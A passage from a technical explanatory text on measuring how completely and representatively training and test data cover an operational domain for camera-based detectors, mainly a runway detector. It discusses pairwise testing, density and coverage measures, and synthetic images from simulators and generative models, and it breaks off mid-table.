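Studies of ordinary software support pairwise testing because they found that many errors come from a single condition or an interaction between two. Gladisch and colleagues apply the method to camera systems for cars. Their first example is a child crossing the road against the lights at a junction. Experts described the scene with ten parameters, including time of day, street condition, shadows and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. These give 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after excluding wet or icy streets without reflections.

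The researchers used PICT, an open-source tool that generates covering arrays. PICT covered all 321 admissible pairs with 21 test cases, the triples with 73, and combinations of four values with 210. Each test case is a description that a developer can give to a simulator or to a team with a camera.

Eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the pairs, or 54.5%. Starting from these, the tool added 15 test cases to cover the rest. The total of 23 is slightly more than the 21 needed from scratch, but the developer has to produce fewer new images.

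Gladisch and colleagues then compared the covering array with random sampling. In 100 trials, 21 random test cases missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 missed about three. Even 100 sometimes missed one or two. Random sampling quickly covers most pairs but takes much longer to find the last few. Data from real driving would probably miss more pairs, because conditions like ice are rarer on the road than they were in the trials.

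They also examined what happens when a developer discovers a missing parameter. A model of roads and lanes with 15 parameters had 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 test cases covered all 6,604 pairs of parameter values. Adding road friction, with four values, quadrupled the combinations, but a new set built from scratch needed no more test cases than before. Extending the existing set took 63 new tests because the earlier ones had all used normal friction. When the researchers gave the old tests random friction values instead, they usually needed no new tests. A developer who is rendering images can therefore vary conditions that are not yet on the list and record their values.

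For the public datasets, Gladisch and colleagues treated every object class as a parameter with two values, present or absent. The training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, covered 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairs of values from two different classes, and the validation images covered 82.9%. A larger dataset from Audi covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs.

These figures are less informative than they appear. The Cityscapes gaps mostly involve three labels that have the same value in every image, including the one for the camera car. To fill these gaps, the developer would need images without the camera car, which may be useless if the camera is always mounted behind the bonnet. The validation set's lack of tunnels matters more. Neither analysis covers rain, fog or darkness as conditions, so the high percentages don't show that the datasets include difficult weather.

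It is also unclear whether evidence about software faults applies to neural networks. A program may fail because one line handles two particular settings badly, whereas a network's error rate can rise gradually as several mild difficulties combine, such as haze, dusk and a worn runway at long range. Covering all pairs is a sensible minimum, but there is no established reason to stop at pairs.

### Measures for continuous parameters

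Distance and path angle don't divide naturally into bins, so some measures avoid bins. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues compared several such measures in *Coverage-driven synthetic data generation for machine learning assurance* (2024).

The *convex hull* is the tightest convex boundary around the data, and coverage is its volume divided by that of the ODD. New data inside the hull does not change this figure, so the measure does not detect internal gaps. The older approach cone has six parameters with fixed ranges, so 64 images, one at each combination of extreme values, would give 100% coverage even though none would show an ordinary approach. Calculating the hull also becomes computationally demanding as parameters are added.

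The hull also does poorly if the ODD has holes or curved edges. Christensen and colleagues found that their method did much better on artificial two-dimensional domains of this kind. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) proposes a more flexible boundary called an *alpha-shape*, whose parameter α controls how closely it follows the data. The shape shrinks to the data points themselves as α approaches zero and becomes the convex hull as α grows without limit. The developer has to choose a value between these extremes.

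The *union of spheres* places a sphere around each data point and treats everything inside as covered. This can reveal internal gaps, but the result depends heavily on the radius. Suppose the ODD covers distances from 1 to 6 km, and there are images at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 km. In one dimension, each sphere is just an interval:

| Radius | Combined length of the intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km | 1.5 km | 30% |
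| 0.5 km | 3 km | 60% |
| 1 km | 6 km | 120% |

Values exceed 100% when the calculation counts overlaps twice or, as here, includes parts of the intervals outside the ODD. Trimming the outer intervals would reduce the last figure to 100%, but that figure would still come from only three images. With several parameters, the developer must also decide how many degrees of path angle are equivalent to a kilometre of distance.

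*Kernel density estimation* replaces each sphere with a smooth bump and averages the bumps to estimate how densely the data fills each region. For one parameter, the estimate is

f(x) = (1 / (N · h)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where N is the number of images, xᵢ is the value for image i, K is the shape of the bump, and h is its width. A developer can treat places where f exceeds a threshold as covered. Hirschle and colleagues found that their density-based measure scaled better than the alternatives and could locate thinly covered regions.

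The developer still has to choose the bump width and the threshold. Because the density always adds up to 1, adding thousands of images at 2 km lowers it everywhere else, so a region at 5 km can drop below the threshold even though no images were removed. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a measure based on the expected error of the density estimate can never reach 100%. Such a measure can indicate whether more data is still improving the estimate, but it gives no natural point at which to stop collecting.

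Developers can also plan the values in advance. In *Latin hypercube sampling*, they divide the range of each parameter into as many equal strips as there are images, then place exactly one image in each strip of every parameter. Ten images of an approach would include ten different distances and ten different path angles. But this doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of distance and angle appears. All the distant images could have steep path angles and all the near ones shallow angles. The strips also form 100 boxes, and ten images fill only 10 of them. EASA and the aerospace company Collins recommend such sampling in a report, to support a count of examples in each part of the ODD. Stefani and colleagues object that sampling provides coverage only on average, while EASA's wording suggests that developers have to cover everything.

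### Testing whether the proportions are right

Filling cells is a question of completeness. For representativeness, the developer compares the proportions in the data with a target distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examine three measures for this. If pᵢ is the target share of bin i, qᵢ is its share in the data, and n is the number of images, then

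χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

V = √(χ² / n),

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The first is the statistic of the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. Its weakness is that n multiplies the whole sum. Suppose 5% of approaches should be at dusk, but 5.1% of the images are. The limit for χ² is 3.84. With 1,000 images, χ² is about 0.02 and the dataset passes. With a million images, χ² is about 21 and the dataset fails, so a large simulated dataset can fail a tiny difference just because of its size.

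Cramér's V removes the effect of n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is particularly sensitive to bins that should contain data but don't. One such bin would make D infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each a share of one in a million. They propose treating D below 0.05 and V below 0.1 as excellent, and D of at least 0.5 or V of at least 0.4 as a failure. EASA sets no such limits.

Their process requires a target for each parameter. Developers derive it from real operational data if possible, and otherwise from representative simulations, physical assumptions, or expert knowledge and standards, in that order of preference. They first check representativeness, which requires at least one data point in every bin of each parameter and then acceptable values of D and V. They then check completeness across combinations. If either check fails, they add data and start again, because new images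 for one combination also change the proportions.

The two invented 100-image datasets from the discussion of completeness and representativeness show why developers need both checks. Dataset A has 25 images in each of four cells. Dataset B nearly matches the real proportions but has no images of a wet runway at dusk.

| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | 0 | 1 |
| D and V for light | 0.49 and 2.06 | 0 and 0 |
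| D and V for surface | 0.26 and 0.95 | 0.0001 and 0.01 |
| D and V for all four cells | 0.76 and 3.66 | 0.04 and 0.07 |

Dataset B passes the first check perfectly because it contains both kinds of light and both surfaces in the right proportions. B still has excellent scores on D and V when they include all four cells, because the missing cell is so rare, and only the completeness check detects the gap.

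The two requirements can also conflict. If the developer adds 25 images of a wet runway at dusk to dataset B, dusk makes up 24% of the images instead of 5%, and V for light rises to 0.87, a clear failure. The developer could avoid this by keeping the extra images in a separate test set.

Stefani and colleagues tried the representativeness check on eight parameters from their collision-avoidance simulations, and four passed both parts. Relative altitude failed. Its data filled about 90% of the bins but mostly lay within 500 ft of zero, while the target distribution was much broader, so D was 1.04. They acknowledge that the target may be wrong, because they assumed a normal distribution instead of measuring real encounters.

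They report a V of only 0.17 for the same parameter and rate it as good. This value may be wrong. For time to closest approach, their V of 0.0013 and at most 1.97 million rows imply a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, the test would reject only above roughly 123, yet they report that it did reject. They may also have divided by the number of bins minus one, as some versions of Cramér's V do. If so, the stated formula would give about 1.7 for altitude, which would then fail on both measures.

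### Reaching full coverage with rendered images

The runway developer can fill the empty cells with a simulator. Twelve well-chosen images are enough to cover every pair of conditions. Eight cover rain and snow at each of the four distances, and the other four cover dusk and night in clear and hazy weather. Covering every cell takes 104 images, one for each empty cell.

| Coverage | Real images | With 12 rendered images | With 104 rendered images |
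|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Triples | 23% | 52% | 100% |
| Complete cells | 13% | 23% | 100% |

The figure for triples in the middle column applies to one suitable choice of twelve and would vary slightly with another.

Cheng and colleagues did much the same with a detector for cars ahead. They started with five images and six conditions, such as weather and number of lanes. Their program chose the missing combinations and passed them to a driving simulator, which set the weather and camera angle and took a snapshot. Six generated images covered the remaining pairs, including every pair with sunny or cloudy weather.

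This kind of coverage is guaranteed from the start, because the count uses the same settings that the simulator used to assign each image to a cell. If a software error made every "wet" runway look dry, coverage would still be 100%. A tagger that examined the images instead of the recorded settings could reveal the error.

The 100% figure therefore shows only that someone requested every listed combination. This is useful for planning tests, because nobody can overlook a listed cell. Rendering 59 images per cell instead of one would meet the minimum count without showing anything more. The developer could also match any target distribution by setting the simulator to draw from it, and the measures of representativeness would then mainly confirm that the simulator sampled as instructed.

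For this reason, developers should report real coverage and synthetic-only coverage separately, which here are 13% and 87%. The combined figure would still be 100% if 110 of the cells had real images, but the developer would then depend on the simulator for only ten cells.

### Faults in covered cells

The detector can have an undetected fault in a cell even if the cell contains real images. Suppose it misses one in ten wet runways at dusk. A single test image from that cell would fail to reveal the problem nine times out of ten, and it takes 29 independent test images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Images in the training set don't count as tests of the cell.

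Stefani and colleagues make the same point with a model from software testing. A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Filling a cell meets only the first condition. In the runway example, a reflection might weaken the network's response to the runway's edges, but the detector could still find this particular runway because its painted markings are unusually clear.

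An experiment by Cody and colleagues suggests how much a count can miss. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. For each image, they recorded the digit, whether it had a closed loop, the amount of ink, and the image's position in a map of image similarity learned by a separate network. They separated test images whose pairs of values all occurred in the training data from those with at least one new pair.

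| Rotation | Images with all pairs covered | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 of 10,000 | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 of 10,000 | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 of 10,000 | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, accuracy was lower on images with pairs missing from the training data, so the count did identify harder images. But at 45°, about three quarters of errors were on images whose pairs all appeared in the training data. The share of test pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%.

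Cody and colleagues present the study as evidence that coverage is related to error. The relationship they found is between error and the share of training pairs missing from the test data, which rose from 4% to 28%. A developer who wants to know whether training prepared a model for its test conditions needs the share of test pairs missing from the training data, which barely changed. The recorded values did not include the angle of rotation, which caused the errors. When the researchers also left out the position in the learned map, the only factor that depended much on rotation, they found no relationship between coverage and error.

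## Making images for chosen conditions

A cell such as "dusk, clear weather, wet runway, 2 to 3 km away" describes only part of an image. The developer also has to choose an airport, an exact position and attitude, a date and time, and everything else in view. Some methods let the developer set nearly all of these, while others take most of them from an existing photograph.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), the first joint report by EASA and Daedalean, sorts synthetic data into three classes. Class 1 contains basic transformations of real data, such as rotating, scaling or brightening a photograph. Class 2 contains more advanced transformations, such as combining parts of several photographs. Class 3 contains images generated fully or mostly by computer, usually through 3D rendering. Rüter and colleagues made images of all three classes, including 2,800 each of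 classes 1 and 2, to fill the same gap, people on the ground seen from 70 to 103 m. Their work therefore allows a fairly direct comparison of what each class involves.

### Transforming real photographs

For class 1, Rüter and colleagues started with photographs from below 70 m, in which people look too large, and shrank each one until the people had the size typical of the greater heights. The detector needed images of 800 by 800 pixels, but only 346 of the shrunken photographs were still that large, so they cut photographs at random places and joined up to four of them into one image. They took the target sizes from real photographs at the missing heights. A developer without such photographs would have to calculate the sizes from the height and the camera's focal length.

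Shrinking a photograph imitates height well because a person seen from above has little depth, but it imitates distance from a runway poorly because a runway is long. From 1 km before a 3 km runway, the far end is 4 km away and looks a quarter as wide as the near end. From 3 km before it, the far end is 6 km away and looks half as wide as the near end. If the developer shrinks the photograph taken from 1 km to a third of its size, the near end has the right width for 3 km, but the far end is only half as wide as it should be.

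Editing a photograph to change its lighting has similar limits. A developer can darken a daytime photograph, but the runway lights will still be off. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, point out that a runway keeps its shape at night, but its colours and texture change and lights outline it.

Fog depends on how far away each part of the scene is. Koschmieder's law gives the brightness of a pixel in fog as

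I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = 0.05^(d/V),

where J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and V is the visibility, here the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 3 km, a runway 2 km away keeps about 14% of its contrast, while grass 100 m away keeps about 90%. A uniform grey layer over the whole photograph would fade both equally. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, describe an early use of the law in FRIDA, a set of 90 computer-generated street images from 2010. Its makers gave each of 18 scenes four foggy versions. They had a distance for every pixel because they had built the scenes themselves, whereas for a photograph the developer has to estimate the distances.

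Developers also apply transformations at random during training. *YOLO-RWY* (2024), for example, describes a runway detector trained on images with random changes to colour, geometry, blur, weather and image quality. These changes add variety but don't target a particular cell, and developers can't count the images in each cell unless the software records every change.

### Combining parts of photographs

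For class 2, Rüter and colleagues cut 52 people out of aerial photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds without people, such as forests, lakes and pavements. They rotated and flipped the cut-outs, varied the contrast, and matched the size to the missing heights. A script placed up to 15 people in each image and used their positions to write the labels.

The pasted people had no shadows and sometimes had unnaturally sharp edges. Some stood on water or on top of trees. The researchers could have prevented these placements by marking the permitted areas in every background, but that would have taken much more manual work.

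Recombination is most useful when the missing condition is an object, such as a vehicle on the runway. It helps less with conditions that affect the whole scene. To make a picture of a runway at dusk, the developer needs a dusk background, and anything pasted onto it has to match the direction and colour of the light.

### Rendering the whole scene

With class 3, the developer no longer needs a photograph of the condition, but rendering programs differ in what the developer can change.

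Virtual globes such as Google Earth lay satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. They offer real airports all over the world, which is a considerable advantage, since Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2021) found in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* that airport location was the most critical parameter to vary. In Google Earth Studio, a developer can set the camera's position, rotation and field of view, and the date and time. But the ground looks as it did in the satellite photographs, so the developer can't choose a wet runway. According to *LARD*, Google also doesn't disclose how it combines and adapts these photographs, which may introduce biases.

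Flight simulators add control over weather and light. Chigot and colleagues used X-Plane 12 to choose the position, attitude, weather and time for images of 207 airports. They rendered the same airports by day and by night, so the choice of airport could not cause differences between the two sets. The simulators are commercial products, and users need their own copies of X-Plane 12 and Flight Simulator 2020, according to *LARD dataset*, deel-ai's project page for the runway generator.

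Game engines such as Unity and Unreal also give the developer control over individual objects, but someone has to build or buy the scenes. Song and colleagues describe SYNTHIA, a virtual city built in Unity in 2016. It provides more than 213,000 images with different seasons, weather and daylight, and labels each pixel as one of 13 categories, such as road or pedestrian. Labelling an image by hand costs roughly $13 to $26, based on the average of $0.86 per segment and 15 to 30 segments per image that Song and colleagues cite.

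Of the three classes, class 3 took Rüter and colleagues the most work. They made its images in Unreal, with downloaded scenery and virtual people. Earlier work with the same tools had produced bad labels for people hidden behind other objects, so they removed most of the trees and water. They also disabled some gravity settings because people placed on slopes kept falling over. These changes improved the labels and poses, but they also removed cases where people are half hidden by trees, which a drone looking for a safe landing site may well encounter.

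### From a sampled position to a labelled image

The original LARD generator shows how rendering works in practice. Suppose the developer wants a runway 2 to 3 km away.

1. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of the runway's four corners. This is the only manual labelling.
2. The generator draws a position and attitude from the approach cone. It might choose 2.5 km from the aiming point (a marking 300 m beyond the start of the runway), a vertical path angle of 3° and a lateral angle of 1°.
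3. It converts these into a camera position, here about 131 m above the runway and 44 m to one side of its centreline, and writes this to a scenario file with the camera's rotation.
4. Google Earth Studio renders the image and saves the camera data.
5. The generator projects the four corners into the image, and the smallest upright box around them becomes the detector's label.

Users then have to crop 300 pixels from the top and bottom to remove Google's watermark, and move the labels up by 300 pixels to match.

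After the first step, the developer can generate any number of labelled images of that runway. These labels can be more accurate than those of real photographs. Chigot and colleagues also had photographs from an aircraft flying approaches in the United States, with labels calculated from GPS positions, and found that miscalibration or clouds could make these labels wrong.

In step 2, the first version of LARD drew values from a normal distribution centred on the middle of each range. This makes ordinary approaches common and extreme ones rare. A normal distribution also has no fixed limits, which may help explain why a later study found more than a third of the training images outside the approach cone.

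The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, or about 451 per runway, which *LARD* explains as a compromise. With thousands of images per runway, many would be nearly identical and a network might memorise them. A few dozen per runway would include fewer extreme positions, and someone would have to record the corners of many more runways.

The paper's figures for the test set don't add up. It gives a total of 2,315 images but lists 2,221 synthetic and 103 real ones, which makes 2,324. The last two digits of 2,221 are probably swapped, because the synthetic images show 79 runways with about 28 images each, and 79 × 28 = 2,212. Adding the 103 real images to 2,212 gives 2,315. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) also reports 2,315 test images. The number of real images has apparently grown since the paper, because Chigot and colleagues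 say LARD has 1,800. Anyone who reports coverage of LARD should therefore state the release and count the files.

### What LARD 2.0 changed

Bougacha and colleagues replaced the single image source with five: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. One scenario file can produce a picture of the same approach from each source. They also replaced the normal distribution with a uniform one, so values near the edges of each range are as common as values near the middle.

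Using several sources made labelling harder because each places the runways slightly differently. If a 45 m wide runway is 5 m further left in one source than in the label, the label misses 11% of the runway's width. This share is the same at every distance because the runway and the error shrink together. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the corners separately for each source. They placed a virtual camera directly above the start of each runway, pointing down, and discarded pictures with missing markings. A network trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures then located the stripes at the threshold, and a geometric calculation converted the two nearest corners into coordinates. If the network makes a mistake on one of these pictures, every label for that end of the runway will be wrong in the same direction.

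The dataset covers the 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports that had good enough imagery. These airports have about 980 runways. About 147,000 images were planned, 30 of each runway from each source. Quality control removed roughly a quarter, leaving around 110,000. About 18,000 of the roughly 29,400 images planned from Bing Maps remained, compared with about 26,000 from Flight Simulator. Some images were removed because the camera was below ground or inside a hillside, and others because they had missing markings or wavy runways.

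These losses matter for coverage because they don't occur at random. Airports surrounded by hills and places with poor satellite photographs are more likely to lose images. The scenario files list every planned image, so developers should remove the rejected ones before measuring coverage.

Bougacha and colleagues also published benchmark results, measured by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more runways with accurate boxes and makes fewer false detections. In one experiment, they compared a detector trained to find runways only within the normal ODD with one also trained on the Extended ODD, the band just beyond the normal limits.

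| Runways that count as correct | Trained on the normal ODD | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ODD only | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| Normal and Extended ODD | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Extended mAP | 0.688 | 0.698 |

The second detector does worse in the first row largely because it finds 7,808 of the 8,178 runways in the outer band, and these count as false detections. The last row uses a new score that accepts whichever of the outer runways give the detector its best result, which avoids penalising a detector for what it does at the edge of the ODD. By the paper's definition, the new score should never be lower than ordinary mAP on the normal ODD, but the first detector has a new score of 0.688 and an ordinary mAP of 0.697.

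The other experiment is more relevant to choosing a renderer. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors: five on a single source each, five on each combination of four sources, and one on all five sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others, and had clearly the lowest overall score. Among the single sources, Google Earth Studio gave the best result, perhaps because it combines satellite photographs with 3D buildings.

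A detector can evidently learn the look of one program's images as well as the look of runways. Using several programs for each cell reduces this risk. But all the test images were synthetic too, so a developer can't use the benchmark to determine which program's images look most like those from a real camera.

### Changing weather and light with generative models

A generative model learns from a large collection of images and produces new ones. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. The prompt can be text, such as "a runway in heavy rain at dusk", or a layout that marks which pixels should be runway, grass or sky. Song and colleagues trace the use of such layouts for street scenes to 2017. To alter a photograph, the developer can add some noise and have the model remove it, or have the model redraw only a selected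 area.

These images don't clearly belong to any one of the three classes. A repainted photograph resembles class 2, while a scene generated from noise is closer to class 3, even though the model learned from real pictures.

Generative models are attractive mainly because a developer can use them to put new weather into a photograph of a real airport. *YOLO-RWY* mentions a landing system by Pal and colleagues that uses a diffusion model to create different weather conditions. But a simulator calculates a picture from its settings, while a generative model produces one that is plausible for the prompt, and the two pictures can differ in several ways.

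Text prompts are too vague to set many parameters. "Haze" doesn't specify a visibility, and asking for a runway "2.5 km away" doesn't guarantee that it will appear at the right size in the image. A layout can fix the runway's size and position, but not the weather.

Conditions that usually occur together in the model's training images may also appear together in the images it generates. For example, if a developer asks for falling snow over a wet runway, but most training images of falling snow also show white ground, the model may cover the runway in snow. The image then belongs in the snow-covered cell, and the cell the developer wanted to fill is still empty.

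Adding more noise to the photograph lets the model change the weather more, but also lets it move the runway's edges. If too little is added, the photograph hardly changes and the rain may be invisible.

*Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) describes GenFuzzer, a program that finds the main object in a picture and uses Stable Diffusion to replace it with a different one. In one example, it replaces a dog in the back seat of a car with a panda. GenFuzzer then tries to filter out poor images automatically using three measures. SSIM compares the new image's brightness, contrast and structure with the original's. FID compares image features extracted by a neural network. The third measure uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to score how well the image matches the prompt.

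| Images | Accepted by SSIM | Accepted by FID | Accepted by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (COCO) | 49% | 92% | 58% |
| Leaves | 59% | 89% | 98% |
| Small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) | 29% | 8% | 13% |

The paper prints 20.56% for the last figure, but it also reports 226 accepted images out of 1,800, which is 12.56%. The percentages depend on the thresholds and on a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current generators. The disagreement between the measures is more informative. SSIM penalises any large change from the original, so it could reject an excellent day-to-night conversion. CLIP compares the image with the prompt, but a high score for "a wet runway at dusk in rain" doesn't prove that all three conditions are visible.

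Labelling is the other difficulty. Song and colleagues report that early generative networks gave little fine control and sometimes deformed objects, which made automatic labelling less feasible. Chigot and colleagues chose a simulator in 2025 partly because they thought generative models couldn't produce labels automatically. That view is a little too strong for a repainted photograph, since the developer can keep the original label if the runway hasn't moved.

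Even a small movement can matter, however, when the runway is far away. Suppose the repainted runway is two pixels to the side of the original, and each box is as wide as the near end of the runway. At 280 m, where the runway is 143 pixels wide, the area shared by the old and new boxes is 97% of their combined area. This falls to 74% at 3 km, where the runway is about 13.3 pixels wide, and to 54% at 6 km, where it is about 6.7 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the image, in which each position represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the runway at 6 km is narrower than one block.

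The developer could keep the runway unchanged by letting the model repaint only its surroundings. The runway's label would still be correct, but the image might show a dry, sunlit runway in a rainy landscape. This method is better for changing the background than the light, the weather or the surface.

### Comparing the methods

These ratings are for a runway camera and are necessarily rough.

| Method | Control | Variety | Label accuracy | Realism | Effort |
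|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformation | Size, brightness, blur | Low, because the scenes stay the same | High if the label changes with the image | High for small changes | Low |
| Recombination | Objects and their positions | Limited by the available photographs | High for pasted objects | Hard edges, missing shadows | Medium |
| Virtual globe | Position, attitude, date and time | Many airports, little weather | High after calibration | Real ground, but some distortion | High at first, then low |
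| Flight simulator | The same, plus weather and light | Many airports and conditions | High after calibration | Depends on the program | As for globes, plus licences |
| Game engine | Nearly everything | Limited by the scenes someone builds | High, except for hidden objects | Depends on the scenes | High |
| Generative model | Approximate | High | Uncertain | Often convincing, but details may be wrong | Low to generate, high to check |

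A flight simulator is the obvious choice for most cells in the runway example because it can set distance, light and weather together. The developer should still confirm that the chosen simulator can show all three kinds of surface. Virtual globes can add backgrounds to the clear-weather daytime cells. Generative models seem best for adding variety to cells that other methods have already filled, because an image that shows the wrong condition does less harm there.

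### Checks before an image counts

Whatever the method, an image should count towards a cell only after it has passed some checks.

1. *Position:* the developer recalculates the distance and angles from the camera data and the runway corners for that image source. A runway 45 m wide should be about 13 to 20 pixels wide at 2 to 3 km with the camera settings used earlier.
2. *Scene:* the camera is above ground, the markings are present, and no object is in an impossible place.
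3. *Condition:* the requested light, weather and surface are visible, and none of the other parameters has changed.
4. *Label:* the projected corners lie on the runway's visible corners, and every runway that needs a label has one.
5. *Origin:* the record includes the program and its version, the settings or prompt, and any original photograph. Without this, nobody can reproduce the image or keep it in the same dataset as its original.

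Software can do much of the checking for position and origin, but checking the condition is harder. With a simulator, the developer can render the same view twice and change only one setting. If the "wet" and "dry" pictures are identical, the setting has no effect. With a generative model, it is better to have a person or a classifier assign the image to a cell without seeing the prompt, because a reviewer who knows that the picture is supposed to show rain may be too willing to see it.

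Such a check will miss some errors. Suppose 70% of the generated images show the requested condition, and the check accepts 95% of these but also 20% of the others. It would accept 72.5% of all the images, and about 8% of those accepted would not show the requested condition. If the developer used one accepted image to fill each of the 104 cells that had no real images, about nine of those cells would contain a wrong image. Using several images per cell, or adding a second independent check, would reduce this number considerably.

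The label needs a separate check because projection gives the runway's position even when fog hides it. If visibility is 1 km, a runway 2.5 km away keeps only about 0.06% of its contrast. A difference of 100 brightness levels in clear air would shrink to less than a tenth of one level, so an 8-bit image would contain no trace of the runway, but the generator would still draw a box around its position. The developer can change the label to "no visible runway" or, if the system isn't meant to work in such fog, exclude the condition from the ODD.

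When an image fails, the developer should record the reason and leave the cell empty until a replacement passes. Trying again with a new random position may help if the camera was inside a hillside. But if the program can't depict the condition at all, the developer will need another program or a real photograph to fill the cell.

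## Using synthetic images to find gaps in a training set

A count of recorded conditions shows which cells are empty, but not in which cells the detector is likely to fail. To help find those cells, the developer can render probe images for every cell, then compare them with the training images and run the trained model on them.

Probes are also useful for real images without recorded conditions, such as landing videos from YouTube, since some of the frames may closely match a probe.

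### Probes and control cells

In the runway example, real training images fill 16 of the 120 admissible cells, with 100 images in each. All 16 cover daytime in clear or hazy weather. Probes for these cells are as important as probes for the other 104, because they serve as *controls*. The training set is known to contain these conditions, so if the probes for a control cell look unfamiliar, the cause is probably the rendering and not a lack of data.

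Thirty probes per cell make 3,600 images, 480 of them in control cells. For each distance band, it is best to choose 30 views, each with its own airport, position and attitude, and render them in every combination of light, weather and surface. The probes for a clear day and a clear night then differ only in the light. As with any test images, the airports should not appear in the training set.

Developers of other systems may find a suitable existing set. Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) published *SynPeDS*, a set of synthetic street scenes for testing pedestrian detectors, with detailed records of the pedestrians and their surroundings. They designed some scenes to vary conditions that affect safety or make detection harder, but they don't claim that the set is complete. *Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (2020) describes a simpler standard for judging a dataset of grey geometric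 shapes. Designers write down the spread of sizes, positions and brightness they expect, such as sizes from 30 to 120 pixels, so they can check whether the images vary enough.

### Measuring whether training images are nearby

The first test compares probes with training images. Developers pass each image through a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers, such as the 4,096 numbers from one layer of VGG16, a network trained on everyday photographs. Each list is a point in *feature space*, where images that look alike should lie close together. Comparing the images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because moving a picture by one pixel can change many of its values without changing how it looks.

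Researchers who build image generators have a formula for a similar problem. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, wanted to know how much of the variety in a set of real images a generator reproduces. They measure the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. To look for gaps in training data, the developer puts the probes in the place of the real images and the training images in the place of the generated ones:

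coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1[at least one training image lies within rₖ(xᵢ) of xᵢ].

Here N is the number of probes, xᵢ is the position of probe i, and rₖ(xᵢ) is the distance from that probe to the kth-nearest other probe. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With k = 5, a probe counts as covered if some training image is at least as close to it as the fifth-nearest other probe.

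Even perfectly matched sets don't quite give 100% coverage. If both sets are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution, each of a probe's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be a probe or a training image. The probe is uncovered only if its nearest five neighbours are all probes, so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%. Adding more probes lowers the expected coverage, even if the training set stays the same. With ten probes for every training image, each neighbour has a 10/11 chance of being a probe, so the expected coverage of perfectly matched sets is 1 − (10/11)⁵, or about 38%.

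The developer should also calculate rₖ separately for each cell. If rₖ were calculated over all the probes together, a probe's nearest neighbours would mostly be the same view with a slightly different surface or sky, because every cell at a given distance shows the same 30 views. The radius would then be tiny, and hardly any probe would count as covered.

An older measure, recall, draws the spheres around the images under test, which here would be the training images. A single photograph far from all the others would then have a large sphere and seem to cover a large region. Naeem and colleagues tested both measures on pairs of identical 64-dimensional distributions. Recall was 0.67 and coverage was 0.97, where the ideal score is 1. They then added unusual generated images to two sets of pictures. Recall rose by more than 11% on one set and more than 15% on the other, while coverage rose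 by less than 2%.

Newer work has found problems with coverage as well. *Position* (2025) applied simple sanity checks to the existing measures of realism and variety, and every measure failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a version of coverage meant to be more robust and easier to interpret. The main limitation for finding gaps is that one nearby training image covers a probe, but a network may need many more to learn a condition.

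The choice of network also affects the result. Naeem and colleagues compared real and generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to images of their sound frequencies. Coverage was only 0.02 with features from a network trained on photographs, although the generated recordings included many different digits. Coverage was 0.65 with features from an untrained network with random weights.

Runway photographs are much closer to the images VGG16 was trained on, but a distant runway takes up so little of the photograph that features of the whole image mostly describe fields and sky. The developer can first crop the image to the area around the runway, or use features from the detector itself. The detector's features show which images it treats as alike, but a detector trained only on daylight images may place a night scene close to a dark afternoon. It is therefore worth using at least two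 kinds of features and looking closely at any cells where the results differ.

### Correcting for rendering style

Every probe comes from a simulator, while the training images in the example all come from a camera. Rendered images may have cleaner edges, smoother grass or less noise, and these differences also increase the distance between probes and training images. Suppose that each probe is 4 units from its fifth-nearest other probe, and that five probes in each of three cells have the following distances to their nearest training image.

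| Cell, 2 to 3 km away | Real training images | Distance to the nearest | Within 4 | Within 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear, wet (control) | 100 | 5.8, 6.1, 6.6, 7.0, 7.5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dusk, clear, wet | 0 | 6.9, 7.3, 7.8, 8.6, 9.4 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
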